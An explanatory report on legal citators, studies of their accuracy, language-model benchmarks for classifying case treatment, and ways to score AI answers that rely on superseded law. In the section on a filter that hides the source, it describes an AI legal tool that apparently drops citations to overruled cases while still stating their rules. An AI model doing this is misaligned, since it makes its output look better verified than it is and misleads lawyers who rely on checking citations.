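The idea of a citator is about two hundred years old. Kirschenfeld cites a history that credits Supreme Court Justice Joseph Story with marking cases "D" for doubted or "O" for overruled in a printed table. Checking a case still starts with finding every later decision that cites it. US courts issue thousands of decisions a day (Gao, *Building a Citator with AI, A Progress Report*, 2025), and the large legal publishers pay lawyers to read them. Shepard's and KeyCite rely on human editors (LawNext, *New Citators from vLex and Paxton*, 2024), though some newer services use language models instead.

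The publisher then separates a case's direct history from its citing references. Direct history covers the same dispute as it moves through the courts, including any reversal on appeal. Citing references are decisions in other disputes, which may follow the case, reject it or only mention it. The distinction matters because an appeal court that reverses a judgment changes the outcome for the parties, while a court in another dispute may have no power over the case it criticizes.

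Each citing reference then gets a label for its treatment of the case. Shepard's uses a fixed vocabulary with published definitions. Kirschenfeld quotes four of them, paraphrased here:

| Shepard's label | What the later court did | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Distinguished by | Found that the facts differed or called for a different application of the law | Yellow triangle |
| Criticized by | Disagreed with the reasoning or result, perhaps without the power to change the case's authority | Yellow triangle |
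| Questioned by | Doubted that the case was still valid because of a later event, such as an overruling or a new statute | Orange box with a Q |
| Overruled in part by | Expressly nullified part of an earlier decision of the same court | Red hexagon |

KeyCite took its phrases from the language of court opinions. Kirschenfeld found no published definitions for them, so users had to guess how "declined to follow" differed from "disagreed with".

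Choosing a label is partly a matter of judgment. Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, is building an open citator and a set of expert labels for testing it. At least two legal professionals read each case, and a third settles disagreements (Gao, 2025, *Citator Expert Annotation Project*). If the experts can't reach consensus on a citation, they label it "Ambiguous." Commercial citators give a single label, so their users can't see which labels were hard to decide.

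Finally, the service reduces all the labels to a symbol beside the case's name, which generally reflects the most serious treatment. A red KeyCite flag means that a case is no longer good for "at least one point of law", according to Thomson Reuters' *What is a citator?* A yellow flag means less serious negative treatment. New Zealand's citators use much the same colors, although CAUL's *Essential Legal Research Skills NZ* notes that a case there can get a yellow symbol just because a later court "explained" it.

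This step loses much information. In a set of 227 cases with yellow KeyCite flags, Kirschenfeld counted 57 different phrases that the flag stood for. Shepard's symbols were more informative. In a smaller set, all 20 cases with an orange Q had the label "questioned by".

### One case from citation to flag

The Eleventh Circuit decided *Mulhall v. Advance Security* on 22 April 1994. Kirschenfeld compared its entries in three citators, using data from around the start of 2015.

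KeyCite listed 14 negative treatments of *Mulhall* and Shepard's listed eight. The most severe in both was the same federal trial court opinion, which KeyCite labeled "declined to follow" and Shepard's labeled "criticized". Kirschenfeld read the opinion and judged both labels accurate. Since a trial court cannot overrule an appeals court, the opinion did not change *Mulhall*'s authority, and both services gave the case a yellow symbol.

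The third citator, Bad Law Bot from the research company Fastcase, was a simple program that searched opinions for the standard phrases lawyers use to note what later happened to a case. It listed only two negative treatments of *Mulhall*, but one was more serious than anything the larger services had put at the top. Another trial court had cited *Mulhall* and added that the Eleventh Circuit had overruled it "on other grounds" in footnote 52 of *Manders v. Lee* (2003). The phrase means that the overruling concerned a different point from the one the court was citing *Mulhall* for.

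If that court was right, *Mulhall* was no longer good law on at least one point, which calls for a red flag under Thomson Reuters' definition. KeyCite may have missed the footnote or interpreted it differently, and Kirschenfeld doesn't establish which. Either way, two accurate labels produced a flag that didn't indicate *Mulhall* might have been partly overruled.

### Why a flag does not settle a particular use

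Everyone who looks up *Mulhall* sees the same yellow flag, but people cite the case for different points and in different courts. A lawyer in Georgia who relies on a part that *Manders* did not overrule can ignore the overruling, and can probably answer a trial court's criticism. A lawyer who relies on the overruled part has a serious problem, which the yellow flag understates.

Red flags can have the opposite problem, marking a whole case when only one of its points is no longer good law. In the version of *Dunn* with two points, a red flag would be right about the eviction rule but irrelevant to the rule on emails. A University of San Diego research handout tells students who see a red flag to find out which point of law is no longer good, and not to use the case for that point.

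The importance of a negative citation also depends on the citing court's jurisdiction. A federal trial court in Massachusetts rejected a test from *United States v. Dorfman*, a decision by a federal trial court in Illinois. The courts disagreed about whether to consider what the government as a whole knew or only what the officer who signed the affidavit knew. KeyCite recorded the disagreement as "rejected by" with a yellow flag, though the Massachusetts decision is not binding on judges in Illinois. A guide from Vanderbilt University therefore gives low priority to citing cases from other jurisdictions. It advises reading published decisions before unpublished ones, and starting with cases that discuss the relevant point in depth.

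The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a case is good law. A citator depends on someone citing the case and someone recognizing what the citation meant. Nobody had overturned *Reynolds*, the earlier example, but its account of *Casey* was outdated. Two decisions can also contradict each other without either mentioning the other. Kirschenfeld argues that a citation index alone cannot establish that a case is bad law, and certainly not that it is good law. Software that filters AI answers by blocking every flagged case would therefore remove some sound citations and leave some bad ones.

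One response is to check a passage instead of a whole case. Legal Tech Monitor's *Filevine Takes On Shepard's and KeyCite* (2026) describes a citator from Filevine, a legal software company, that lets users highlight the words they want to rely on. It then looks for later opinions that undercut that passage, including opinions that never cite the case. This suits the way lawyers use precedent, but Filevine's product manager, John Rizner, confirmed that a lawyer who checks one holding might not learn that a court had reversed the case on another. The lawyer may not need to know this for the point at hand, but would probably want to before citing the case to a judge.

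### Hellyer's test of three citators

The most important evidence on accuracy comes from Paul Hellyer, a law librarian at William & Mary, who published a comparison of three citators in the *Law Library Journal* in 2018. According to Filevine's *Open Letter to Users of Westlaw and LexisNexis* (2026), he looked up 73 published Ninth Circuit decisions from January 1984 in Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite. He collected all 357 citing relationships (pairs of cases in which one cites the other) that at least one service had labelled negative. He then read the citing opinions and decided for himself how each had treated the earlier case.

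All three services labelled the treatment negative in only 53 of the 357 relationships (15%), and they agreed on the type of negative treatment in 40 (11%). Judged against Hellyer's own reading, Shepard's failed in 33% of relationships, KeyCite in 38% and BCite in 72%. A service failed if it left out the relationship, labelled it positive or neutral, or labelled it negative but described the treatment wrongly, for example by marking an overruled case "distinguished".

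The 15% figure is often quoted against Shepard's and KeyCite, but it is low largely because of BCite. BCite was right in only 28% of relationships, so all three could have been right in at most 28%. The failure rates imply that Shepard's and KeyCite were both right in between 29% and 62% of relationships, which is still poor for products that lawyers use to verify their work.

Hellyer's results depend on one reader's judgment, though he made some allowance for this. *Validate Your Authority* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026), which reused his annotations to test language models, explains that he marked relationships as ambiguous where reasonable experts might disagree. About 8% were ambiguous, and removing them left 329. He also accepted more than one label where several were reasonable, such as both "criticized" and "questioned". He showed his results to the three vendors before publication and answered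 some of their criticisms in the article.

Hellyer's main reply rests on conflicts between the citators rather than on his own judgment. For almost 90% of the negative labels, at least one citator conflicted with another. Either these conflicts have right answers and at least one service is making many mistakes, or they don't and the services are presenting opinions as facts. The argument is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement is error. A service that labels a close call "criticized" when another chooses "questioned" hasn't misled anyone very badly.

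Most of the treatments were fairly mild. Demir and Canbaz found the full text of the citing opinion for 239 of the relationships. Hellyer judged just 10 of these to be neutral, so false alarms were rare. In 156 of the 239 (65%), an accepted label was that the later court had distinguished the case, declined to extend it or otherwise limited it. Only 30 (13%) involved a reversal, an overruling or something similar, so the failure rates don't measure the chance that a citator will miss an overruling.

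But the services also made mistakes on the four cases in the sample that the US Supreme Court had later overruled. According to Kristina Niedringhaus, who reviewed the study for Jotwell, all three citators misidentified at least one of these overrulings, and one described three of the four cases as something other than overruled. A service that records an overruling as a mere distinction may then misclassify later opinions that mention the overruling. Four cases are too few to rank the services on serious errors, and that ranking is less clear than their overall failure rates suggest.

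Niedringhaus also reports that the services had more trouble interpreting decisions than finding them. Some of the decisions they left out were unpublished, and unpublished decisions usually carry less weight. Mislabeling a published decision is worse, because a user who sees the entry may decide not to open the decision.

### What all three services missed

Hellyer could count only relationships that at least one service had labelled negative, so his sample left out any negative treatment that all three missed. The services' true failure rates are therefore probably higher than the ones he reported.

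Suppose there were 400 negative relationships and the three services together found 357. A service that failed on 118 of the 357 would have a measured failure rate of 33%. It would also have missed the other 43, so its true failure rate would be 161 out of 400, or 40%. The size of the correction depends on how many relationships all three services missed, which is unknown.

Statisticians can sometimes estimate such a number from the overlap between independent searches. If two people each find most of the typing errors in a text and their lists are nearly identical, few errors probably remain. The method works badly here because the services are unlikely to miss cases independently. All of them would have difficulty when a court rejects an old rule without naming the case behind it, so nearly identical lists could mean only that they had all found the easy cases.

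The study also doesn't measure how often the flag is wrong. *Mulhall* had 14 negative treatments in KeyCite and eight in Shepard's, but both gave it a yellow symbol. A citator that misses one criticism among several will usually show the same symbol, but if it misses the only overruling, it can show a yellow flag instead of a red one, or no flag. A case-level error rate could be much lower than 33%, and it would be more useful to someone who looks only at flags.

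The sample came from one court and one month, and the decisions were more than thirty years old when the study appeared. The results may not apply to recent cases, state courts or today's services.

### Other comparisons

Kirschenfeld's study, published two years before Hellyer's, supports the finding that labels vary. Its 116 cases all had yellow flags and no negative direct history in KeyCite. Shepard's and KeyCite chose the same most negative citing case for 31 of them. The two services gave identical labels for 12 of the 31, always "distinguished by", and nearly identical labels for two more. For the remaining 17, Kirschenfeld judged Shepard's label accurate in 11 and KeyCite's in nine. That difference is far too small to show that either service is better, especially since Kirschenfeld had to write the definitions for KeyCite's phrases.

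In 2013, Susan Nevelow Mart, a law library director, examined whether Shepard's and KeyCite find the same relevant cases. Her team used 90 cases and their headnotes, the short summaries of individual legal points that publishers add to an opinion. Only 33% of the results overlapped. Of the results Shepard's returned, 42% were relevant and missing from KeyCite, while 31% of KeyCite's results were relevant and missing from Shepard's. The results include positive and neutral citations, so these figures don't measure the error rate for flags, but they suggest that neither service's list is complete.

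The newer comparisons come from vendors. For Filevine, a competitor of Westlaw and Lexis, Rizner counted the negative treatments in reported opinions that each service listed for one case, *Freedom Mortgage Corp. v. Engel*. Westlaw had 28 and Lexis had 13, with an overlap of about 41%. Rizner concluded that users of either service might miss opinions that the other had. However, these figures imply that the services shared 12 of 29 distinct opinions, so Lexis lacked 16 that Westlaw had, while Westlaw lacked only one. The test also doesn't show how many of the labels were right, and one case chosen by a competitor is weak evidence about either service in general.

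LexisNexis published a much larger comparison in 2026. The company searched Westlaw for "admissibility of evidence" in June, limited the results to 2004–2024, and took the first 1,000 cases that were also on Lexis. LexisNexis' *Shepard's Signal™ vs. Westlaw® KeyCite®* (2026) gives these results:

| Symbol | Shepard's | KeyCite |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Orange (validity questioned) | 0.8% | Not used |
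| Yellow | 23.2% | 20.3% |
| Green (positive treatment) | 24.5% | Not used |
| Blue (analysis available) | 47.6% | Not used |
| None | 1.3% | 77.3% |

LexisNexis emphasizes that Shepard's gave a symbol to 98.7% of the cases and KeyCite to only 22.7%. Nearly all of that gap comes from green and blue symbols, which don't warn of a problem. When only red, orange and yellow symbols are counted, Shepard's figure falls to 26.6% and KeyCite's stays at 22.7%. More symbols may help a researcher choose what to read, but they don't make a citator more accurate.

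LexisNexis also reports that the two services identify cases that are no longer good law at nearly identical rates. This result isn't directly comparable to Hellyer's, because LexisNexis compared totals, while Hellyer compared the services on the same citing relationships and read the opinions to see which labels were right. The LexisNexis percentages work out to 26 red-flagged cases in Shepard's and 24 in KeyCite, which could be almost the same cases or completely different ones. Even if Shepard's flagged all 24 of KeyCite's cases, both services could have missed others.

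Kirschenfeld's sample contains such disagreements. KeyCite had given all 116 cases yellow flags, but Shepard's gave 52 of them (45%) red symbols and showed no negative treatment for seven. The 45% is not a general disagreement rate, because Kirschenfeld chose only cases with yellow KeyCite flags, which excluded every case that both services had marked red. In the larger set from which the sample came, KeyCite had given red flags to 3,465 of the 3,800 cases that Bad Law Bot considered negative. The two services may well agree on most plainly overruled cases and differ on the rest. LexisNexis could test this by publishing how many of its 1,000 cases had a red symbol in both services and having outside lawyers read the cases on which the services differed.

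Free Law Project's labels could help with the negative treatments that every commercial service missed, because its volunteers look for them by reading the later opinions instead of starting with what a citator has flagged. By September 2025 they had analyzed more than 7,600 citations in over 180 Supreme Court opinions, and nearly 4,000 citations had final labels. The Supreme Court usually explains at some length how it is treating an earlier case, so its opinions are probably easier to label than a trial court's passing remark. The volunteers had also started on lower federal courts and state courts, where fewer labels were final.

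## Language models as classifiers of case treatment

Citators are expensive mainly because lawyers have to read so many opinions, so several groups have tried using language models to read them instead. The model gets a later opinion and the name of an earlier case cited in it, and has to classify how the opinion treats that case. For example, if the model gets the 2019 decision of Westmark's supreme court and the case name *Dunn v. Castell*, it should answer "overruled".

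This task starts with a pair of cases that someone has already matched. A citator also has to find the pairs, since even a perfect classifier would miss an overruling if it never received the right pair. Finding them is harder than classifying them, because a court can overrule a case without naming it. Bad Law Bot, the program that picked up the footnote about *Mulhall*, could detect an overruling only if a third opinion cited the overruled case and noted what had happened to it. Ed Walters, a co-founder of the company that built it, told LawNext that the vast majority of overturned cases never get such a citation.

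### A test on Hellyer's cases

Demir and Canbaz tested four models on 239 of the relationships that Hellyer had annotated. The models chose one label for each, first from five broad categories and then from a longer list of specific labels like those in Shepard's. An answer counted as correct if it matched any label Hellyer had accepted, and 46 relationships had more than one accepted label.

| Model | Accuracy, broad labels | Accuracy, fine labels |
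|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.1% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 76.0% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.3% | 66.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 69.5% | 53.6% |

These scores are for prompts without worked examples. Adding three examples lowered broad-label accuracy for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The scores are less impressive than they look because one kind of treatment dominates the data. A program that always answered "limited or distinguished" would get 65% on the broad labels, and one that always answered "distinguished by" would get 55% on the fine ones, slightly more than Qwen3. Gemini 2.5 Flash's lead over GPT-5-mini on the broad labels could also be due to chance, since the 95% interval for its score runs from 73% to 84%. The published figures imply that GPT-5-mini's fine-label score covers only 223 relationships, none of them neutral.

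The counts for Gemini 2.5 Flash, worked out from its precision and recall, show where it went wrong:

| Broad label | Relationships with this label | Times the model chose it | Times it was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited or distinguished | 156 | 131 | 124 |
| Criticized or questioned | 49 | 34 | 27 |
| Invalidated | 30 | 25 | 21 |
| Conflict noted | 16 | 34 | 12 |
| Neutral | 10 | 15 | 5 |

"Invalidated" matters most to a lawyer, because it covers overrulings, reversals and abrogations. The model found 21 of the 30 examples, or 70%. With so few examples, its true recall could be from about 52% to 83%. The 70% may also be slightly too low, because the model gave only one label per relationship. When Hellyer had accepted two, the model could choose a correct one and still be counted as missing the other.

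Most of the 30 were probably among the easier invalidations to recognize. In the fine labels, 23 of the 31 invalidating entries describe a court reporting an overruling or abrogation that had already happened, which judges usually do explicitly. The other eight describe a court overruling or reversing the case itself. GPT-5-mini gave the exact label for 13 of the 18 entries marked "overruling recognized by", but only two of the six marked "overruled" and neither of the two marked "reversed by".

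### Average Severity Error

Accuracy treats all mistakes alike, although confusing "criticized" with "questioned" does little harm and missing an overruling can ruin an argument. Demir and Canbaz therefore gave each broad label a severity score: 5 for invalidated, 4 for criticized or questioned, 3 for limited or distinguished, 2 for conflict noted and 1 for neutral. The Average Severity Error is the average distance between the right score and the score of the model's answer:

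average severity error = sum of |predicted severity − true severity| / number of relationships

One of the models' mistakes involved an Illinois bankruptcy court that refused to follow the rule in *In re Matthews*, writing that it led to "unintended and inequitable results." The model answered "criticized or questioned" (4), while the reference label was "limited or distinguished" (3), for an error of 1. Demir and Canbaz consider both answers defensible. Another mistake involved a court that corrected a claimant for reading *Kail v. Heckler* too broadly. The model treated the correction as narrowing *Kail* itself and answered "limited or distinguished" (3), but the treatment was neutral (1), for an error of 2.

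Suppose a model labels ten relationships and makes only these two mistakes. Its accuracy is 80% and its average severity error is (1 + 2) / 10 = 0.3. If it had instead called two overruled cases neutral, its accuracy would still be 80%, but its average severity error would be (4 + 4) / 10 = 0.8.

The severity measure shows differences that accuracy alone does not show. GPT-5-mini was more than six points more accurate than Qwen3 on the broad labels, but their average severity errors were almost the same (0.53 and 0.54), so GPT-5-mini made fewer mistakes, but they were more severe on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest average error, 0.39. Assuming that any acceptable label counted as no error, its 50 wrong answers were off by an average of nearly two steps on the scale.

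The measure ignores the direction of an error. Calling an overruled case neutral counts as a 4-point error, and so does calling a neutral citation an overruling, though the first mistake could put bad law in a brief and the second mostly wastes a lawyer's time. The even spacing is also arbitrary, since it makes four mild confusions as bad as one missed overruling. Demir and Canbaz also report the median error and treat a median of zero as a significant result, but any model that gets more than half its answers right has a median of zero.

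### An easier task than a citator's

The model's 21% error rate is not directly comparable with the 33% failure rate that Hellyer found for Shepard's. Hellyer counted relationships that Shepard's had left out as failures, but the models never had to find relationships. He also required the specific treatment to be right, while the 21% is for five broad categories.

Demir and Canbaz write in describing their experiment that they gave the models only the paragraphs discussing the cited case, but in their limitations section they write that they supplied the full opinion, which averages about 7,300 tokens. If the first description is right, the models skipped the difficult step of finding the relevant passage. Demir and Canbaz found opinions in which the decisive information appeared only in a footnote, as it did for *Mulhall*.

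The data also contains almost no ordinary citations, as only ten of the 239 relationships were neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash recognized five of those ten. Each of the ten had already misled a commercial service, so the model would probably do better on routine citations. But most of the citations a citator handles are routine, and this test can't show how many of them a model would wrongly flag.

All four models date from 2025, and better ones have replaced them, though not every replacement necessarily reads case law better. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) tested older and newer models on a related task, deciding whether the cited page of an opinion supports a statement. When the case was right but the page was wrong, GPT-5 caught 55.5% of the errors in court opinions. GPT-5.4 caught 48.5% in its standard mode and 59.8% with extended reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 56.3%, slightly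 fewer than Gemini 2.5 Pro at 58.3%. These newer versions are no longer the latest either, and the result may not carry over to case treatment.

### Finding the overruled case in a long opinion

A second benchmark, from *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025), tested models on whole opinions. It used 236 pairs from the US Supreme Court, each made up of an overruling decision and the case or cases it overruled. The pairs come from the Constitution Annotated, an official reference work that lists a decision as overruled only if a majority of the Court expressly overruled it. The median overruling opinion is 17,607 words long.

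Each model received the overruling opinion and three kinds of question. The first was open-ended and asked which case or cases the decision had overruled. The second named the overruled case and asked whether the decision had overruled it. The third asked whether the older case had overruled the newer one, which is impossible.

| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the overruling | Rejected the reversed version |
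|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |

The wrong answers to the open question took several forms. *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991) overruled two cases, and one model named only one of them. For *Garland v. Washington* (1914), which overruled *Crain v. United States*, one answer was a case that the opinion mentions but doesn't overrule. Another was *Miles v. Graham*, which the Court decided eleven years later and the opinion doesn't mention. Ordinary software could catch that last kind of error by checking that the named case appears in the opinion and predates it.

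GPT-5 was much worse on old cases. It answered the open question correctly for 82% of overrulings since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of those from 1810 to 1881. Zhang and colleagues blame archaic language and training data that consists mostly of modern law. That may be right for GPT-5, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell only from 75% to 65% over the same periods. The earliest group also has only 17 pairs.

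Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on shallow rules, because they reject impossible chronologies easily but have trouble confirming real overrulings. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because the right answer was always "true" for the second question and always "false" for the third, so a model's general willingness to commit to an answer affects both scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" to the second question 131 times. For at least 73 pairs, it must have named the overruled case when asked openly but failed to confirm the same overruling when asked directly. That looks more like excessive caution than a failure to understand the opinion. GPT-5, however, rarely abstained and wrongly denied 55 of the overrulings.

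Qwen3's scores are hard to believe, because each opinion expressly overrules a case and the model was then near the top of a ranking for long documents. A technical problem seems at least as likely an explanation as a failure to understand the law. The benchmark has no pairs in which a later decision cites an earlier one without overruling it, so it can't provide a realistic false alarm rate.

### The Free Law Project's citator

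For the nonprofit's first experiment, Gao and the team took 149 overruled Supreme Court opinions from a list on Congress's website and added randomly chosen opinions that had not been overruled, for about 1,000 records in all. Their software, Eyecite, found every reference to the cited case, including short forms such as "the *Miranda* case" and "id." They gave the model the six sentences before and after each reference and asked it whether the Court had overruled the case.

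They also told the model whether the text came from the lead opinion, a concurrence or a dissent. A dissenting judge may write that the majority has overruled a case even when the majority avoids the word, so a dissent is useful evidence but does not state what the Court held. They prompted the model to repeat the case's name throughout its analysis so that it wouldn't mix up similarly named cases.

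Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the only model with recall above 90% and F1 above 80%, and only Mistral Large had precision above 80%. Claude's precision was therefore between 67% and 80%. At 90% recall and 75% precision, it would have identified 134 of the 149 overruled cases and produced about 45 false positives.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is older than GPT-5, which confirmed only 75% of the overrulings in the other benchmark. The short excerpts probably helped Claude, because it didn't have to find the overruling sentence in a very long opinion. But the prompts and test cases also differed, so the two results aren't a controlled comparison. Excerpts can also miss an overruling, since a court may announce it several pages away from any mention of the case's name.

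The mix of about 15 overruled opinions to 100 others, which Gao calls realistic, seems to include far too many overruled opinions for a working citator. In LexisNexis's comparison, only about 2.5% of cases had a red symbol. If 25 of 1,000 cases were overruled, a model with the same error rates would catch about 22 and raise about 52 false alarms, so only 30% of its flags would be right. A person would have to check the flags before they appeared beside a case's name.

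The project's next test will be harder and more realistic. Its annotation scheme sorts negative treatments by severity and by whether the later decision belongs to the same dispute, so the model will have to do more than recognize an overruling. The software is also supposed to answer "Unverifiable" when it isn't confident or can't find good evidence for its answer. According to Gao, by September 2025 the volunteers had finished a first reading of about 1,000 citations from lower federal courts and nearly 300 from state courts, in addition to their work on the Supreme Court.

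Free Law Project's *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025) promised to complete and launch the citator in 2026. On 17 November 2026, Hicks wrote that the organization was still building and testing it. For finding overturned cases, Hicks recommended a commercial citator, "or ours once it's ready".

### Accuracy figures for commercial AI citators

Nearly all performance figures for AI citators come from the companies that sell them. In July 2024, the legal startup Paxton reported 94% accuracy for its citator on 2,400 examples from a Stanford dataset. According to Demir and Canbaz, that dataset only tests whether a citator can tell if a single sentence, shown without the surrounding opinion, overrules a case. The test therefore does not measure whether a citator can find that sentence in an opinion or recognize milder treatments.

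While developing its citator, Cert, the legal publisher vLex found that AI could label the relationship between two cases with high accuracy about 60% of the time. It hired editors for the other 40%, and they spent two years reviewing more than 700,000 references. The 60% measures how much of the work vLex could safely leave to the software, so it doesn't contradict Paxton's 94%.

Filevine's citator checks a highlighted passage and tries both to find relevant later opinions and to classify them. It follows citations and searches for opinions with similar reasoning, then uses language models to analyze the results. One analysis can take tens of thousands of model calls, according to TechBuzz (2026). In small internal tests, Filevine measured recall of about 94% on ordinary overrulings where Westlaw and Lexis agreed. Both services had already found those overrulings, so the figure can't show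 that Filevine's tool is better than theirs.

Filevine (2026) also reported that its tool caught all 14 silent overrulings in a test set, while KeyCite and Shepard's caught none. In a silent overruling, the later opinion never cites the earlier one. A perfect score on 14 cases is compatible with a true recall as low as 77%. Filevine gave no false alarm rate for this test either, and a search for similar reasoning could return many opinions that don't conflict with the passage.

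The choice of cases may also have made the test easier. Filevine's John Rizner told TechBuzz that the company built its internal tests from cases where a later court had explicitly found that one opinion overruled another. If Filevine chose the 14 cases the same way, the tool's database probably contained an opinion explaining each overruling. The tool could then have found that explanation instead of detecting the conflict itself. It would have to detect the conflict if no court had yet noticed a silent overruling.

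## Measuring reliance on superseded sources

Citators record how later courts treated a case. To score a generated answer, an evaluator must also decide whether that treatment matters for the sentence that cites the case, because a source can be out of date on one point but still sound on others.

### A date and a point

A citation is superseded if a later authority had displaced the source, on the point the answer cites it for, before the answer's date. In the invented Westmark example, the state's supreme court overruled *Dunn*'s eviction rule in 2019, so a citation to *Dunn* for that rule is superseded in a 2020 answer but not in a 2018 one. The 2020 answer could still cite *Dunn* for its separate rule that an email counts as written notice.

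*Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) links published answers to legal questions with dated versions of the laws they cite. About one in three answers now cites at least one lapsed law. Some of these laws had already lapsed when the answer was published, while others lapsed later. Only the answers that cited an already lapsed law were wrong when written, but a system that retrieves either kind of answer today could pass on outdated law.

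Citing a superseded source for a historical claim doesn't count as a failure. For example, "Until 2019, a Westmark landlord could not evict such a tenant" is true, and *Dunn* is the right case to cite for it.

An older version of a statute can still govern a current dispute, because the applicable version is generally the one in force when the relevant events happened, with some exceptions (*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, 2026). (US courts usually treat an overruling differently and apply the new rule to earlier events as well.) A scorer that always prefers the newest version of a statute would therefore mark some wrong answers as correct. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) has 312 questions about German statutes. Some test whether a model applies the old version of a rule after its amendment, and others test whether it prefers a newer provision when the old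 one governs the facts.

For each citation, a scorer needs:

- the claim for which the answer uses the source, and whether the answer presents it as current or as history;
- the date of the answer and, where it matters, the date of the events;
- the exact version of the source;
- every later event that displaced the source, with its date, the point it affected and the jurisdiction it covers.

One date per event may not be enough. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) points out that a law can enter into force on one date and start to apply on another, and that a court ruling can change a provision's validity without changing its text. Software that only compares versions of a statute would miss such a ruling.

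### How an outdated rule passes every check

The usual checks fail on the earlier Lexis+ AI answer to a question about abortion law. The answer cited *Reynolds* for the "undue burden" standard from *Casey*, which *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) had overruled. Courts now apply rational basis review, a much easier test for a state's abortion law to pass. Magesh and colleagues tried this question before building their benchmark, so the published error rates don't include it.

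| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Does *Reynolds* exist? | Pass, because it is a real case |
| Does *Reynolds* support the statement? | Probably a pass, because it describes the *Casey* standard |
| Is *Reynolds* still good law? | Pass, because no court had overturned it and Lexis showed a positive Shepard's symbol |
| Is *Casey* still good law? | Fail, because *Dobbs* overruled it |

Under the dated definition, the citation fails even though *Dobbs* did not overrule *Reynolds*, because *Dobbs* displaced the standard that the answer cited *Reynolds* for. To catch this automatically, software would have to find the authority behind the cited passage and look up that authority too. This is feasible when the passage names *Casey*, but harder when an opinion states a rule without giving its origin. The software would also raise false alarms when a passage relies on an older case for a point that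 remains sound.

Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake about the undue burden standard with different sources. It cited three practice articles that all discuss the reversal of *Roe* and *Casey*, including one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. A support judge that read those articles should have rejected the citation.

A support check should also catch an answer in which Lexis+ AI wrote that police may make a limited search of a vehicle when the driver can't produce identification. The answer described *Arturo D.*, which had allowed such a search, and cited *People v. Lopez*, which overturned *Arturo D.* on this question. The existence check and a citator check on *Lopez* would both pass, since *Lopez* is the current authority, but reading the decision shows that it rejects the rule. In another answer, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri ban on unauthorized camping on state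 land and cited *Byrd v. State*, the decision that struck the ban down.

Support judges may still miss these errors if they see only an excerpt, such as the passage where *Lopez* describes the old rule before rejecting it. Magesh and colleagues graded answers by hand partly because the reason for an error was often outside the cited document.

### A filter that hides the source

Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw Westlaw's tool state a rule from an overruled or reversed case without citing the case. When asked about the equity clean-up doctrine, which lets a court hearing an equitable claim also decide related legal claims, the tool gave the rule correctly with a citation. It then added an exception without a citation. The wording of the exception appeared in a 2003 Missouri appeals decision listed in the search results below the answer. Missouri's Supreme Court overruled that decision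 on this issue in 2004.

The researchers suspect that the tool writes its statements first and adds citations afterwards, leaving out any case with a red KeyCite flag. They couldn't inspect the system, but the answers they graded are consistent with this explanation. The tool sometimes discussed a red-flagged case, but they never saw it cite one.

A filter that deletes citations to superseded sources makes the citations look better without correcting the answer. Suppose an answer makes five statements, each with one supporting citation, and one of the cited cases is no longer good law. Deleting that citation lowers the share of superseded citations from 20% to zero, but the answer still states the outdated rule. Citation precision stays at 100%, because the old case did support its statement. Citation recall falls from 100% to 80%, but it would fall just as far if the system had dropped a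 citation to a case that is still good law.

The system could even restore its recall by searching for another case that states the same rule and has no red flag. If it found a case like *Reynolds*, every score would be perfect. The deleted citation was also more useful than no citation, since a lawyer who clicked on it would have seen the red flag. Magesh and colleagues call deleting such citations dangerous because it makes the claims most likely to be false harder to verify.

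### Three measures instead of one

A benchmark can expose this behavior by reporting three rates separately:

- superseded citations, as a share of all citations;
- uncited reliance, meaning statements that present a displaced rule as current without citing the superseded source, as a share of all statements;
- valid sources wrongly rejected, as a share of the valid sources that the system could have used.

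Suppose a system drafts 100 statements, each citing a different case, and 10 of the cases are superseded on the point in question. A citator flags 25 of the cases, including 8 of the superseded ones. The other 17 have problems only on points that the answer doesn't use. The system can ignore the flags, delete the flagged citations after writing, or remove the flagged cases before writing:

| | No filter | Deletes flagged citations | Removes flagged cases before writing |
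|---|---|---|---|
| Superseded citations | 10 of 100 | 2 of 75 | 2 of 75 |
| Uncited reliance | 0 of 100 | 8 of 100 | 0 of 75 |
| Valid sources wrongly rejected | 0 of 90 | 17 of 90 | 17 of 90 |

Both filters produce the same superseded citation rate, but only the one that removes the cases before the model writes keeps the eight outdated rules out of the answer, and only if the model doesn't supply them from memory. Both filters also discard nearly a fifth of the valid cases.

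Uncited reliance is the hardest of the three to measure because there is no citation to check. A scorer needs the old and new rules written out for each question and must check every statement for the old rule. The tool's list of retrieved documents can help trace where the old rule came from, as it did for the Missouri case, but proving that the document caused the statement would require a test of causal reliance.

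### Questions built from dated changes

The Stanford benchmark has 11 questions whose correct answer had recently changed because of a federal appeals court ruling. The researchers found the changes in news articles. GPT-4 hallucinated on nine of the questions, Westlaw's tool on six, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI on three each. These figures include every kind of error, and 11 questions are too few to compare the tools.

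Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, offer a better template. They started with 48 pairs of RFCs, the documents that define internet standards, in which a newer RFC had replaced an older one. The publisher's index records every replacement and its date, so nobody had to label the data. From each pair they wrote three answers to the question of which document specifies a given technology on a given date, and they added a fourth from a different pair. The same design works for law:

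| Answer | What it cites | Westmark version | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | The old document, after its replacement | *Dunn* for the eviction rule, in 2020 | Superseded |
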